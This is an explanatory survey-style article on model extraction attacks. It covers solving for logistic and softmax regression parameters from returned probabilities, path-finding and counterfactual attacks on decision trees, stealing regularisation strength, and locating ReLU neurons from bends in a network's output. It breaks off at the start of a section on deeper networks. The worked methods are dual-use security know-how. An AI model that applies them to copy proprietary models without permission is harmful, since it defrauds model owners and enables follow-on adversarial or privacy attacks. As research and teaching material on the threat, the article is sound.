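# Model stealing attacks: equation solving, substitute training and metamodels compared

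## What does stealing a model through its outputs mean?

Model stealing, or model extraction, means recovering or copying a machine-learning model from the outputs it returns for queries. A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets from examples. One model might take a photograph and return the label "cat", while another takes a loan application and returns a probability of default. Companies often sell access to a model's outputs and keep its parameters secret. A customer who collects enough outputs may be able to rebuild the model, or a close approximation, and stop paying for access.

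The earliest attack dates from 2005. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences and found that most of the work dates from 2016 or later. By 2016, several companies were selling predictions by the query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks on two of these services, Amazon's and BigML's. The researchers trained models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's.

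### The query setting

On a typical service of that time, a user uploaded a data set, the provider trained a model on it, and other customers, including any attacker, could then send inputs to the model through a web interface. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and BigML charged between $0.10 and $5, depending on the subscription.

Researchers call the hidden model the target model, the victim or the oracle, and they count one input and its output as one query. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's architecture or parameters. White-box access means the attacker can see both, and grey-box access is anything in between. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses *query access* to cover generated text as well as predictions, so a paid chatbot can be a target, as can an image classifier.

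Black-box attackers differ in how much they know. Someone attacking an image classifier knows without querying it that a slightly cropped photo of a cat should still be labelled a cat, and may have many unlabelled photos to send. They may also know or guess that the owner started from a public model, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note is true of many image classifiers in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Some services take the same numbers the model operates on. Others accept a raw item, such as an email, and convert it in a hidden step, for example into word counts, so the attacker does not know exactly what reached the model.

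Queries cost money, count against daily caps and can attract attention, so papers report an attack's query budget, the number of queries it needs. Large models generally take more queries to steal than small ones, so Oliynyk and colleagues also divide the budget by the target's number of parameters to make attacks on different models roughly comparable.

Copying the weight file is a different attack. An intruder or insider who takes the file from the provider's servers has the exact value of every parameter and needs no queries. Hardware side-channel attacks are also different, because the attacker observes the machine that runs the model, for example through its power use or memory accesses. Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, used side channels to steal decision trees from the protected enclaves of Intel and AMD processors. Their attacker controls the operating system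 or hypervisor and can see which branch the program takes at each node of the tree. The attack also sends ordinary queries, so it overlaps with stealing through outputs, but a customer with only an account can't see those branches.

### What a service may return

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into four classes. For each photograph, it computes a raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all four. A service can return all of this information or very little of it.

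| What the service returns | The answer for one photograph |
|---|---|
| Logits | cat 4.0, dog 3.0, fox 1.0, rabbit 0.0 |
| Probabilities | cat 0.696, dog 0.256, fox 0.035, rabbit 0.013 |
| Top two | cat 0.696, dog 0.256 |
| Label only | cat |

Each step down the table removes information. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an attacker who sees the probabilities can work out the differences between logits (the logarithm of 0.696/0.256 is 1.0, the gap between cat and dog) but not their absolute values. If the service returns only the top two probabilities, the attacker can't see the values for fox and rabbit and knows only that all the other classes share the remaining 0.048. The service could also leave out these two numbers and return only the ranking. With label-only access, the attacker can't even see the gap between cat and dog, because a photograph that barely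 counts as a cat gets the same answer as an unmistakable one.

The precision of an output matters as well as its form, because a probability rounded to one decimal place carries much less information than one given to fifteen. In 2016 the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values with the label, and Tramèr and colleagues credit their most successful attacks to these values. They also found that services leaked more information if they accepted queries with some input features left blank.

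Language models also fit this table. At each step, a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so it works as a classifier with a very large number of classes. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini interface on its Vertex AI cloud platform can return the probability scores of the chosen token and its top alternatives, which corresponds to the third row.

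### What there is to take

"Stealing the model" can mean taking any of several things. The parameters are the weights and biases that training produced. The hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the batch size or the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme weights). The architecture is the number and type of layers and the activation functions they use. The designer also fixes it in advance, and some papers class it as a hyperparameter. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of inputs where the predicted label changes. Behaviour on the task is the ability to give useful answers to the inputs that customers really have.

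An attacker who has a model's architecture and all its parameters also has its decision boundary and behaviour, but a copy that behaves much like the original may have a quite different structure or even belong to another class of model. Attacks on parameters usually assume that the architecture is known. Oliynyk and colleagues mainly distinguish between stealing a model's exact properties and stealing its approximate behaviour.

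Official definitions differ on this distinction. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes model extraction as an attempt to learn a model's architecture and parameters. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes building a functional copy by collecting the target's answers and using them as labels to train a separate model offline. Two reports that an attacker "extracted a model" may therefore describe events with little in common.

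### Theft and reconnaissance

Some attackers want the model itself, because training one is expensive. Jagielski and colleagues cite a hardware cost of $61,000 for a single training run of a 340-million-parameter Google model, and the search for a good design often costs more than the final run. By comparison, 100,000 queries at Google's minimum 2016 price cost $50, though most models sold at that price were much smaller. The victim can also be the provider that trained the model rather than the person who supplied the data. If a provider charges little for training and expects to recover the cost through query fees, a user can train a model there, extract it, and leave before paying enough in fees to cover that cost.

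Others want the copy to help them attack the original. A spammer with a replica of the spam filter can test thousands of messages privately and send only one that passes. Someone attacking an image classifier can use the replica's parameters to compute an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it, and then submit it to the real service. A third use is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Many of these attacks work better with white-box access, which attackers always have to their own copy.

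The attacker's motive determines what counts as a good copy. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes thieves, who want an accurate model, from attackers doing reconnaissance, who want a model that makes the same mistakes as the target.

### Task accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Three standard measures follow from this. Write *f* for the target and *g* for the copy.

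Task accuracy is the probability that *g* gives the correct label for an input drawn from the real task, regardless of the label the target gives.

Fidelity is the probability that *g* and *f* give the same label to an input drawn from some chosen distribution, whether or not that label is correct. It depends on the distribution, and a spammer would choose a different one from a thief.

Functional equivalence requires *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *x*, including inputs that no customer would ever send. The full outputs must match, so if the service returns probabilities, two models that always agree on the label but differ in their probabilities are not functionally equivalent.

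An invented example with ten photographs shows how accuracy and fidelity come apart.

| Photograph | Correct label | Target | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| 4 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog | cat |
| 6 | dog | dog | cat | dog |
| 7 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 8 | dog | cat | cat | dog |
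| 9 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 10 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Task accuracy | | 8/10 | 7/10 | 9/10 |
| Fidelity | | | 9/10 | 7/10 |

Copy B is more accurate than both copy A and the target, so a thief would choose it. But it is useless for finding the target's weaknesses, because its only mistake, on photograph 5, is one that the target does not make. Copy A gets photographs 3, 6 and 8 wrong, and the target gets two of those wrong too. Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the target is imperfect. A copy that was right every time would score only 8/10 on fidelity here, because it would disagree with the target on the two photographs that the target gets wrong.

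An attacker can measure fidelity without knowing the correct labels, by querying the target on any inputs and comparing its outputs with the copy's. Accuracy alone can be misleading, since two models may each score 80% while failing on different inputs.

Neither number is a good guide to how the copy behaves on inputs outside the test. Jagielski and Papernot illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line. A second line, drawn at a slightly different angle, can leave every plotted point on the same side. The second model then has perfect fidelity on those points, but the two models disagree about any new point between the lines.

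### Measuring disagreement

Tramèr and colleagues faced this problem in 2016 and reported two error rates. Test error is the share of inputs in a held-out test set on which the target and the copy give different labels. Uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn uniformly from all possible combinations of feature values. They found that 10,000 such draws gave stable estimates for the models they studied.

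Uniform draws rarely resemble real data. For a loan model they include nineteen-year-olds with forty years of employment, and for an image model they look like static. Because real inputs occupy a small part of the input space, a copy can have a low test error and a high uniform error, and high fidelity on natural data is much easier to reach than functional equivalence. Even a uniform error of zero is only evidence of equivalence, not proof. If 10,000 random inputs produce no disagreement, the true rate could still be around 0.03% at the 95% confidence level, and the disagreements might occur on exactly the inputs an attacker would try.

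Both rates compare only labels. To compare probabilities, the same paper uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a copy gives 0.60, 0.35, 0.04 and 0.01 for the photograph in the four-class example, the label still matches, so the label error is zero, but the distance is 0.099.

Tramèr and colleagues call one minus the error rate "extraction accuracy", but under later definitions this quantity is fidelity, because it doesn't depend on the correct label.

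### Why the exact weights stay hidden

A fourth and stricter goal, a copy with the same weights as the target, is impossible to reach through outputs for most neural networks, however many queries an attacker sends.

In a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common design, each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a bias, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias 1, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. For the input (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the neuron contributes 6 to the next layer. If the weights and bias are multiplied by 4, giving 8, −4 and 4, and the outgoing weight is divided by 4, giving 0.75, the sum becomes 8 but the contribution is still 6. For the input (0, 3), the sums are −2 and −8, so both versions pass on zero. This rescaling works for any positive factor *c*,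 since ReLU(*cz*) = *c* · ReLU(*z*). It fails for a negative factor, which would make the neuron pass on a positive value where it used to pass on zero.

The order of the neurons in a network's layer also can't be determined from its outputs. If two neurons are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Jagielski and colleagues add that a network may contain dead neurons, which never affect the output and so can't be detected from it. At most, an attacker can use queries to learn which class of identically behaving networks the target belongs to.

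In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) determine how much freedom this leaves for nearly every architecture. If the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two units, the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, and some settings reach this maximum. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters but at most 10 such directions, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. They also prove that every such architecture has a whole region of parameter settings for which rescaling and reordering are the only ambiguities. Other settings can have further redundancy, even in a network with no unnecessary neurons.

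Other activation functions have different symmetries. For tanh, an older choice, the only changes that leave the network's function the same are reordering neurons and flipping signs, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026).

Any member of the class does the target's job perfectly, so this limit gives the owner little protection, but it does make functional equivalence the highest realistic goal for an attack on a ReLU network. NIST goes too far in presenting exact extraction of machine-learning models as impossible without qualification, because the argument depends on hidden layers. An ordinary linear classifier that returns probabilities has none, and Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact coefficients of such models. NIST also reports that extracting a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient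 general method is known or expected. But Jagielski and colleagues prove NP-hardness for a different task, checking whether two networks are equivalent when the weights of both are available. For extraction itself, they show that specially constructed networks require a number of queries that grows exponentially with width. This does not establish how hard it is to extract the networks people actually train.

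### Three families of attack

The names of the three main methods come from *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019), a survey of attacks on neural networks. In equation solving, the attacker treats each query as an equation in the target model's unknown parameters and solves the system. In substitute training, the attacker trains a new model to reproduce the target's answers, using them as labels. In metamodel training, the attacker trains a classifier, the metamodel, on the outputs of many models of known design, then uses it to predict the target's attributes, such as its number of layers. Because this method produces a description of the target and no working copy, task accuracy and fidelity don't apply, and success is measured by how often the metamodel predicts attributes correctly.

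## When can parameters be solved for from outputs?

Equation solving works if a service returns numbers computed from the parameters with a formula that the attacker knows and can invert. Logistic regression meets these conditions, and the attack on it takes a few lines of algebra. All the prediction services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed in 2016 supported logistic regression.

### Logistic regression

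A logistic regression model sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of an input's *d* features by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a bias β. The result is a score, *z* = **w**·**x** + β, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The sigmoid rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each probability corresponds to exactly one score. Rearranging the formula gives exp(−*z*) = (1 − *p*)/*p*, and taking logarithms gives *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An attacker who sends **x** and receives *p* can therefore write

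**w**·**x** + β = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The attacker chose **x** and can compute the right-hand side. Only the *d* weights and the bias are unknown, and the equation is linear in all of them. The attacker therefore needs *d* + 1 equations, none of which follows from the others. For a model with two features, queries at (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) would not be enough, because the second feature is always 0 and its weight drops out of every equation.

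Take a target with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. Three well-chosen queries are enough.

| Query | Returned probability | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.6225 | 0.500 | β = 0.500 |
| (1,0) | 0.9241 | 2.499 | *w*₁ + β = 2.499 |
| (0,1) | 0.3775 | −0.500 | *w*₂ + β = −0.500 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives *w*₁ = 1.999 and *w*₂ = −1.000. The small error in *w*₁ comes from the rounding to four decimals.

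If the service rounds to two decimals, the attacker sees 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The scores become 0.490, 2.442 and −0.490, and the solution is β = 0.490, *w*₁ = 1.953 and *w*₂ = −0.979. Each parameter is 2.1% to 2.4% too small in magnitude, but the decision boundary hardly moves because all three shrank by nearly the same proportion. Dividing them by 0.979 gives *w*₁ = 1.994, *w*₂ = −1 and β = 0.5, so the copy's labels differ from the target's only in a thin wedge of inputs.

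Rounding causes larger errors in the calculated score when the probability is close to 0 or 1. A reported 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to scores from 4.18 to 5.29. At (3,0) the example model's probability is 0.9985, which rounds to 1.00, and the formula then gives an infinite score. An attacker would do better to pick inputs with probabilities near 0.5, or to send extra queries and fit the parameters to all the results. Attackers had little need for either in 2016, since BigML reported five decimal places and Amazon 16 significant digits.

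Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on models trained on six binary data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same labels as their targets on every tested input, and their probabilities differed from the targets' by less than 10⁻⁹ in total variation distance. At Google's prices, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. None of the queries depends on an earlier answer, so an attacker can send them all in one batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

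### Models with more than two classes

Softmax regression extends the method to *c* classes. Each class *i* has its own weights and bias, which give a score *z*ᵢ, and the model returns

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*_c))

The sum in the denominator contains every parameter of the model, so a single probability no longer yields a linear equation. Tramèr and colleagues state that the resulting system has no analytic solution, and they solve it numerically. They start with a guess at the parameters, then use an optimiser to reduce a loss function that measures the mismatch between the predicted and returned probabilities for the queried inputs. Ordinary training works in almost the same way, with correct labels in place of the target's probabilities, so existing training code needs little change. With a regularisation term, the loss is strongly convex, so it has only one minimum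 and the optimiser can't get stuck in a worse one.

Their statement is too strong for softmax regression. As in the earlier photograph example, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the gap between the two scores, and that gap is linear in the parameters:

ln(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = (**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ)·**x** + (βᵢ − βⱼ)

With precise probabilities from a softmax model, *d* + 1 independent queries determine all the differences between the classes' parameters, and the outputs depend only on those differences. The other common design, one-vs-rest, trains a separate logistic regression for each class and divides each result by their total. Taking the ratio of two outputs cancels the total but leaves one sigmoid divided by another, and the logarithm of that is not linear in the parameters.

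The researchers tested both designs on Adult, a public data set of census records, using 105 features to predict which of five race categories a person belonged to. They also attacked a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, trained on the same task.

| Target | Unknowns | Queries | Agreement on test inputs | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
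| | | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| One-vs-rest regression | 530 | 265 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| | | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| One hidden layer | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| | | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| | | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| | | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The logarithm method would need only 106 queries for the softmax model, so the small shortfall at 265 queries probably comes from the numerical solver and not from a lack of information. Across all the multiclass data sets, one query per unknown was enough for a perfect match on the tested inputs with either regression design. That took 260 queries on average and 650 at most.

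### What a hidden layer changes

The attack on the neural network minimises the same kind of loss, but the loss is no longer convex because hidden neurons can be reordered, as described earlier. Suppose the optimiser has found weights that reproduce every answer perfectly. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a second perfect solution. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between the two solutions would also be perfect. But at that point both neurons have the same averaged weights, so they act as one neuron and the network generally computes a different function.

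Without convexity, an optimiser can settle in a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though the copy still doesn't match the target. In practice, extra queries reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Across all the multiclass data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 5,410 queries for more than 99.9% agreement with networks of this size, and ten times as many to reach 100% on the tested inputs. They class this as equation solving, although the procedure is very close to training a substitute.

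Knowing the model's type also helps. The researchers attacked the 530-parameter softmax model again as if they didn't know its type, fitting a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. With 5,300 queries, ten times as many as before, the copy agreed with the original on 99.5% of labels, and its probabilities were off by about 10⁻², compared with less than 10⁻⁷ for a copy of the right type. A flexible network can approximate a simple model, but the attacker then has to fit 111,005 parameters.

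### When the solution contains training data

For some models, the unknowns include people's data. Kernel logistic regression computes its scores by comparing the input with stored training examples, so the equations contain both those examples and the weights. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model from 20 images of handwritten digits and solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns. The solution contained recognisable versions of the stored images. In a second test, the target stored 1,257 images but the attackers assumed it stored only ten, and the images they recovered looked like averages of the digits in each class. No prediction service offered this type of model at the time.

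Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries needed for a separate attack on its training data. An earlier group had reconstructed faces from a recognition model by querying it repeatedly to find an image that raised one person's probability, which took about 20,600 queries per face. The model covered 40 people, so all the faces would have taken around 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer. The faces looked the same as those reconstructed from the original model.

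That model had 412,160 unknowns, and the researchers describe their system as under-determined. That description counts one equation per query, but each query returned 40 probabilities. With the logarithm method, 10,305 independent queries with precise answers would have determined the whole function.

### The test on Amazon

Amazon's service converted inputs in a hidden step, so an attacker had to work out the conversion before writing any equations. By default, the service turned each categorical field into a set of 0-or-1 features. It also split each numerical field into bins holding equal shares of the training data, with a 0-or-1 feature for each bin.

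Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by varying one numerical field and searching for the values at which the output jumped, because a jump meant that the input had crossed into a bin with a different weight. The edges also leak how the training data were distributed. Amazon also accepted queries with blank fields and set all the features derived from a blank field to zero. For a linear model, filling in only one field therefore produced an equation with a single unknown weight.

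Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits, with binning switched off, took 650 queries and cost seven cents. Copying a model trained on Adult, with the default settings, took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds and cost 15 cents. Two smaller models cost three and seven cents to copy. All four copies agreed with their targets on every tested input. Amazon's documentation left out some details of the conversion and the type of model, so the researchers guessed them, ran the attack on each guess and checked whether the copy matched.

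### Why decision trees need a different attack

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above 40,000, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Applicants earning 41,000 and 90,000 may reach the same leaf and get the same output. Moving the threshold from 40,000 to 40,500 would change neither output. The output is therefore not a smooth function of the threshold, and an attacker has no formula to invert to find the threshold.

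Tramèr and colleagues also used confidence values to tell the leaves of a decision tree apart. On BigML, each leaf's confidence depended on the training records that had landed there, so two leaves with the same label often had different confidence values. They used the label and confidence together to identify the leaf an input reached. An attacker can then find out which changes to an input lead to a different leaf.

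The path-finding attack begins with an arbitrary input, such as a red object of size 50 in a decision tree where size runs from 0 to 100. The attacker keeps the colour fixed and queries sizes 0 and 100. If the leaf changes, a binary search locates the boundaries, say at 40 and 60. With a precision of 0.001, each boundary takes at most about 17 queries. The attacker then returns to size 50 and tries every other colour. Together, these queries establish the conditions for the first leaf, size between 40 and 60 and colour red, and reveal inputs that reach other leaves. The attacker repeats the procedure from each new leaf until none remain. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of leaves, because every leaf may require a search through all the thresholds on a numerical feature.

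A faster version uses incomplete queries. When a field was blank, BigML's trees stopped at the question that needed it and returned an output for that point. An attacker could start with an entirely blank query, identify the first question by filling in one field at a time, and then work down the tree.

The researchers tested both versions on eight trees that BigML users had made public. Four of the trees show how much the results depend on leaves having distinct names.

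| Tree | Leaves | Distinct leaf names | Complete queries only | With incomplete queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 queries, 100% | 29,609 queries, 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 queries, 92.45% | 4,013 queries, 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 queries, 87.20% | 21,808 queries, 99.70% |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 queries, 100% | 1,150 queries, 100% |

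The percentages show how often the copy agrees with the target on test inputs. If two neighbouring leaves share a name, the search can't detect the boundary between them and misses part of the tree. On the spam tree, the copy made with complete queries agreed with the target on 100% of uniform inputs but only 87.20% of test inputs. The missed leaves evidently covered a tiny part of the input space where real emails often fall.

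The researchers also tested the attack live on the German credit tree, which they put up for sale on BigML from one account and attacked from another. The faster version of the attack recovered the exact paths in about ten and a half minutes, most of which was spent waiting for replies.

Path-finding depends heavily on what the service returns. It can't be used on random forests because they combine the answers of many trees, so no single leaf produces the output. Sander and colleagues add that black-box attacks often miss repeated tests of the same feature along a path. Knowing that a leaf covers sizes from 40 to 60 is enough to copy the tree's behaviour, but it doesn't reveal the order of the tree's tests.

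### Solving for the regularisation strength

Equations can also expose a hyperparameter, as Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, demonstrated. Their target is the regularisation strength, λ. Ridge regression, a linear method for predicting numbers, is the clearest case. It chooses the weights **w** that minimise

‖**y** − **X**ᵀ**w**‖² + λ‖**w**‖²

Here **X** holds the training inputs, one per column, and **y** holds the correct outputs. The first term is the squared error on the training data and the second is the penalty on large weights. At the minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes in every direction, is zero:

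−2**X**(**y** − **X**ᵀ**w**) + 2λ**w** = 0

Dividing by 2 and rearranging gives λ**w** = **X**(**y** − **X**ᵀ**w**). This is one linear equation for each weight, and λ is the only unknown in all of them. Because training or rounding may leave the equations slightly inconsistent, the attack takes the least-squares solution:

λ = **w**ᵀ**X**(**y** − **X**ᵀ**w**) / (**w**ᵀ**w**)

Suppose the training data are two points, *x* = 1 with *y* = 1 and *x* = 2 with *y* = 3, and the trained weight is 1. The model's errors are 0 and 1. Multiplying each error by its *x* and adding gives 1·0 + 2·1 = 2, so λ = 2. Without a penalty, the best weight would have been 1.4, and λ can be calculated from how far the penalty lowered it.

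The attacker must know the training data and the learning algorithm, which is a much stronger assumption than black-box access. A stranger querying a bank's loan model knows neither, so the natural attacker is a customer who uploaded the data, and the victim is the platform that chose λ. Finding a good λ is expensive because the platform has to train and compare many models. Wang and Gong describe a customer who uploads a small sample, lets the platform choose λ, recovers it, and then pays for a single training run on the full data with that λ. In simulations and on Amazon's service, this cost much less than having the platform choose λ on the full data, and the models performed as well.

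The attack also needs the weights. Some platforms let customers download them, and on others the attacker can first recover them by solving the equations for logistic or linear regression. Wang and Gong still obtained accurate estimates of λ from weights stolen this way.

The attack's accuracy depends on how close training came to the minimum. The attack provably recovers λ exactly if the weights are an exact minimum, and its error grows in proportion to small deviations from that minimum. On three regression data sets, with λ ranging from 0.001 to 1,000, the relative error stayed below 10⁻⁴. Ridge regression gave some of the smallest errors because a formula gives its weights directly. Errors were larger for methods that approach the minimum step by step, such as logistic regression.

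The method can recover only hyperparameters that appear in the function being minimised. Batch size and the number of layers do not appear in it, and Wang and Gong leave them to future work.

### Counterfactual explanations

Some services give counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision. A rejected borrower might learn that an income 3,000 higher would have led to approval. This gives an attacker a point on the decision boundary. An attacker who sees only labels can only approach such a point by searching with repeated queries.

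For a linear classifier, one such point can reveal the whole boundary. The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, so it runs parallel to the classifier's weights, which are also perpendicular to the boundary. In the earlier example, the boundary is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 = 0, and the closest point on it to (0,0) is (−0.2, 0.1). The step from (0,0) to that point is −0.1 times the weights (2, −1). The direction of the weights and a point on the boundary together determine the line. The attacker can then find out which side is positive with one ordinary query.

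Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that this method works in any number of dimensions for any differentiable measure of distance, including straight-line distance. The method doesn't recover the scale of the weights. A model with weights 20 and −10 and bias 5 has the same boundary as the example, but at (0,0) it would return a probability of 0.993 instead of 0.622. An attacker who wants to copy the probabilities still needs an output that depends on the scale.

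The choice of distance strongly affects the number of queries. Suppose the service adds up the absolute changes to all the features and looks for the smallest total that crosses the boundary. It then changes only the feature with the largest weight. From (0,0) the answer would be (−0.25, 0), which shows that the first weight is at least as large as the second but doesn't give their ratio. For distances of this kind, Otto and colleagues give a method that normally takes *p* + 1 counterfactual queries for *p* features and 2*p* − 1 in the worst case. The first query reveals the direction in which the service moves its inputs, and the rest provide enough independent boundary points to determine the weights.

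They also study robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough beyond the boundary that small changes don't reverse the decision again. Their bound for the second kind of distance doubles, to *p* + 1 robust counterfactuals and *p* + 1 labels. With straight-line distance, the attacker needs one counterfactual and one label, the same as before if the earlier count includes the label that identifies the positive side. These results assume that the attacker knows the safety margin and that the service always returns the closest possible point.

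Decision trees are vulnerable too, although each answer reveals less. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025), the attacker starts with a box containing every possible input, queries its centre and asks for the nearest point in the box with a different label. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the answer is (0.5, 0.4), the tree must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The attacker splits the box there and repeats the procedure on both parts. If a box contains no point with a different label, every input in it gets the same label. Once no boxes are left to search, the copy gives the same label as the target for every input. The method also works on random forests, because their boundaries are also parallel to the axes.

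The guarantee can require many queries. If feature *i* has *s*ᵢ different thresholds, the analysis by Khouna and colleagues implies a worst case of 2(*s*₁ + 1)(*s*₂ + 1)…(*s*ₘ + 1) − 1 queries for *m* features. Twenty thresholds give a limit of 241 queries if divided equally between two features, and 118,097 if divided equally among ten. Someone who already knew the tree's *n* thresholds would need 2*n* + 1 queries to confirm them, which is 41 in both examples. Khouna and colleagues prove that, when there are at least two features, no other attack that repeatedly divides the input space can guarantee a lower ratio of worst-case queries to these 2*n* + 1 queries.

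They also give a shorter form of the bound, O((*n*/*p*)^*p*), where *p* is the number of features the tree uses. This form is misleading when each feature has few thresholds. With one threshold on each of twenty features, it equals 1, although the thresholds can divide the input space into more than a million regions.

Trees trained on public data sets, including credit and income records, were far from the worst case, and the counterfactual attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding to copy them exactly. For forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, because large forests contain many redundant splits. Path-finding needs outputs that identify leaves, while the counterfactual attack needs a service that always finds the closest counterfactual and lets the user restrict the search to a chosen box. Khouna and colleagues used an exact optimisation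 program to supply these answers. Many explanation tools use faster approximate searches, and if one finds no counterfactual in a box, the attacker can't be sure that none exists.

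## Can a deep network's weights be solved for?

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with a hidden layer by fitting all its weights at once, but the optimiser sometimes converged to weights that didn't match the target's. Later attacks find the neurons one at a time. They rely on the fact that a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces joined at bends, and each bend marks an input at which one neuron switches on or off.

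### Reading neurons off the bends

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

*f*(*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x* − 1) − ReLU(*x* + 1)

The first neuron is on when *x* is above 1, and the second when *x* is above −1.

| Input | Neurons on | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* below −1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| *x* between −1 and 1 | second | −*x* − 1 | −1 |
| *x* above 1 | both | *x* − 3 | 1 |

An attacker can estimate the slope at any point from two nearby queries. The outputs at 0 and 0.01 are −1 and −1.01, so the slope there is −1. The outputs at 3 and 3.01 are 0 and 0.01, so the slope there is 1. The slopes differ, so there must be a bend between 0 and 3.

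Binary search would find the bend, but extending the two lines until they meet is faster. The lines −*x* − 1 and *x* − 3 meet at *x* = 1, at a height of −2, and a query at 1 does return −2. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, use this shortcut and warn that it can fail when several bends lie between the starting points. It fails here if the attacker starts from −3 and 4. The lines are then 0 and *x* − 3, which meet at *x* = 3, and the target does return 0 there, although its bends are at −1 and 1. The slope is 1 on both sides of 3, so measuring it there would expose the error. Carlini and his co-authors found such cases rare in practice.

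The slope changes by −1 at the first bend and by +2 at the second. The attacker knows where both neurons switch and how strongly each affects the output, but not how that effect is split between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. This is the harmless rescaling described earlier.

### The sign problem

The change of slope at 1 doesn't reveal on which side of 1 the neuron is active. At that point, the slope of ReLU(*x* − 1) goes from 0 to 1 and the slope of ReLU(1 − *x*) goes from −1 to 0, so both rise by 1. The functions differ by *x* − 1, a straight line with no bend, so measuring bends alone can't tell them apart.

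In this small example, the slope elsewhere settles the matter. Each neuron could face right or left, which gives four combinations.

| Neuron at 1 | Neuron at −1 | Slope below −1 |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 |
| left | right | −2 |
| right | left | 1 |
| left | left | −1 |

The measured slope is 0, so both neurons face right. But every extra neuron doubles the number of sign combinations, so a layer of 20 neurons has 1,048,576. The signs also matter more in a deep network, because a neuron facing the wrong way feeds wrong values into the next layer. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that one wrong sign typically makes recovery of the next layer fail.

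### More inputs and more layers

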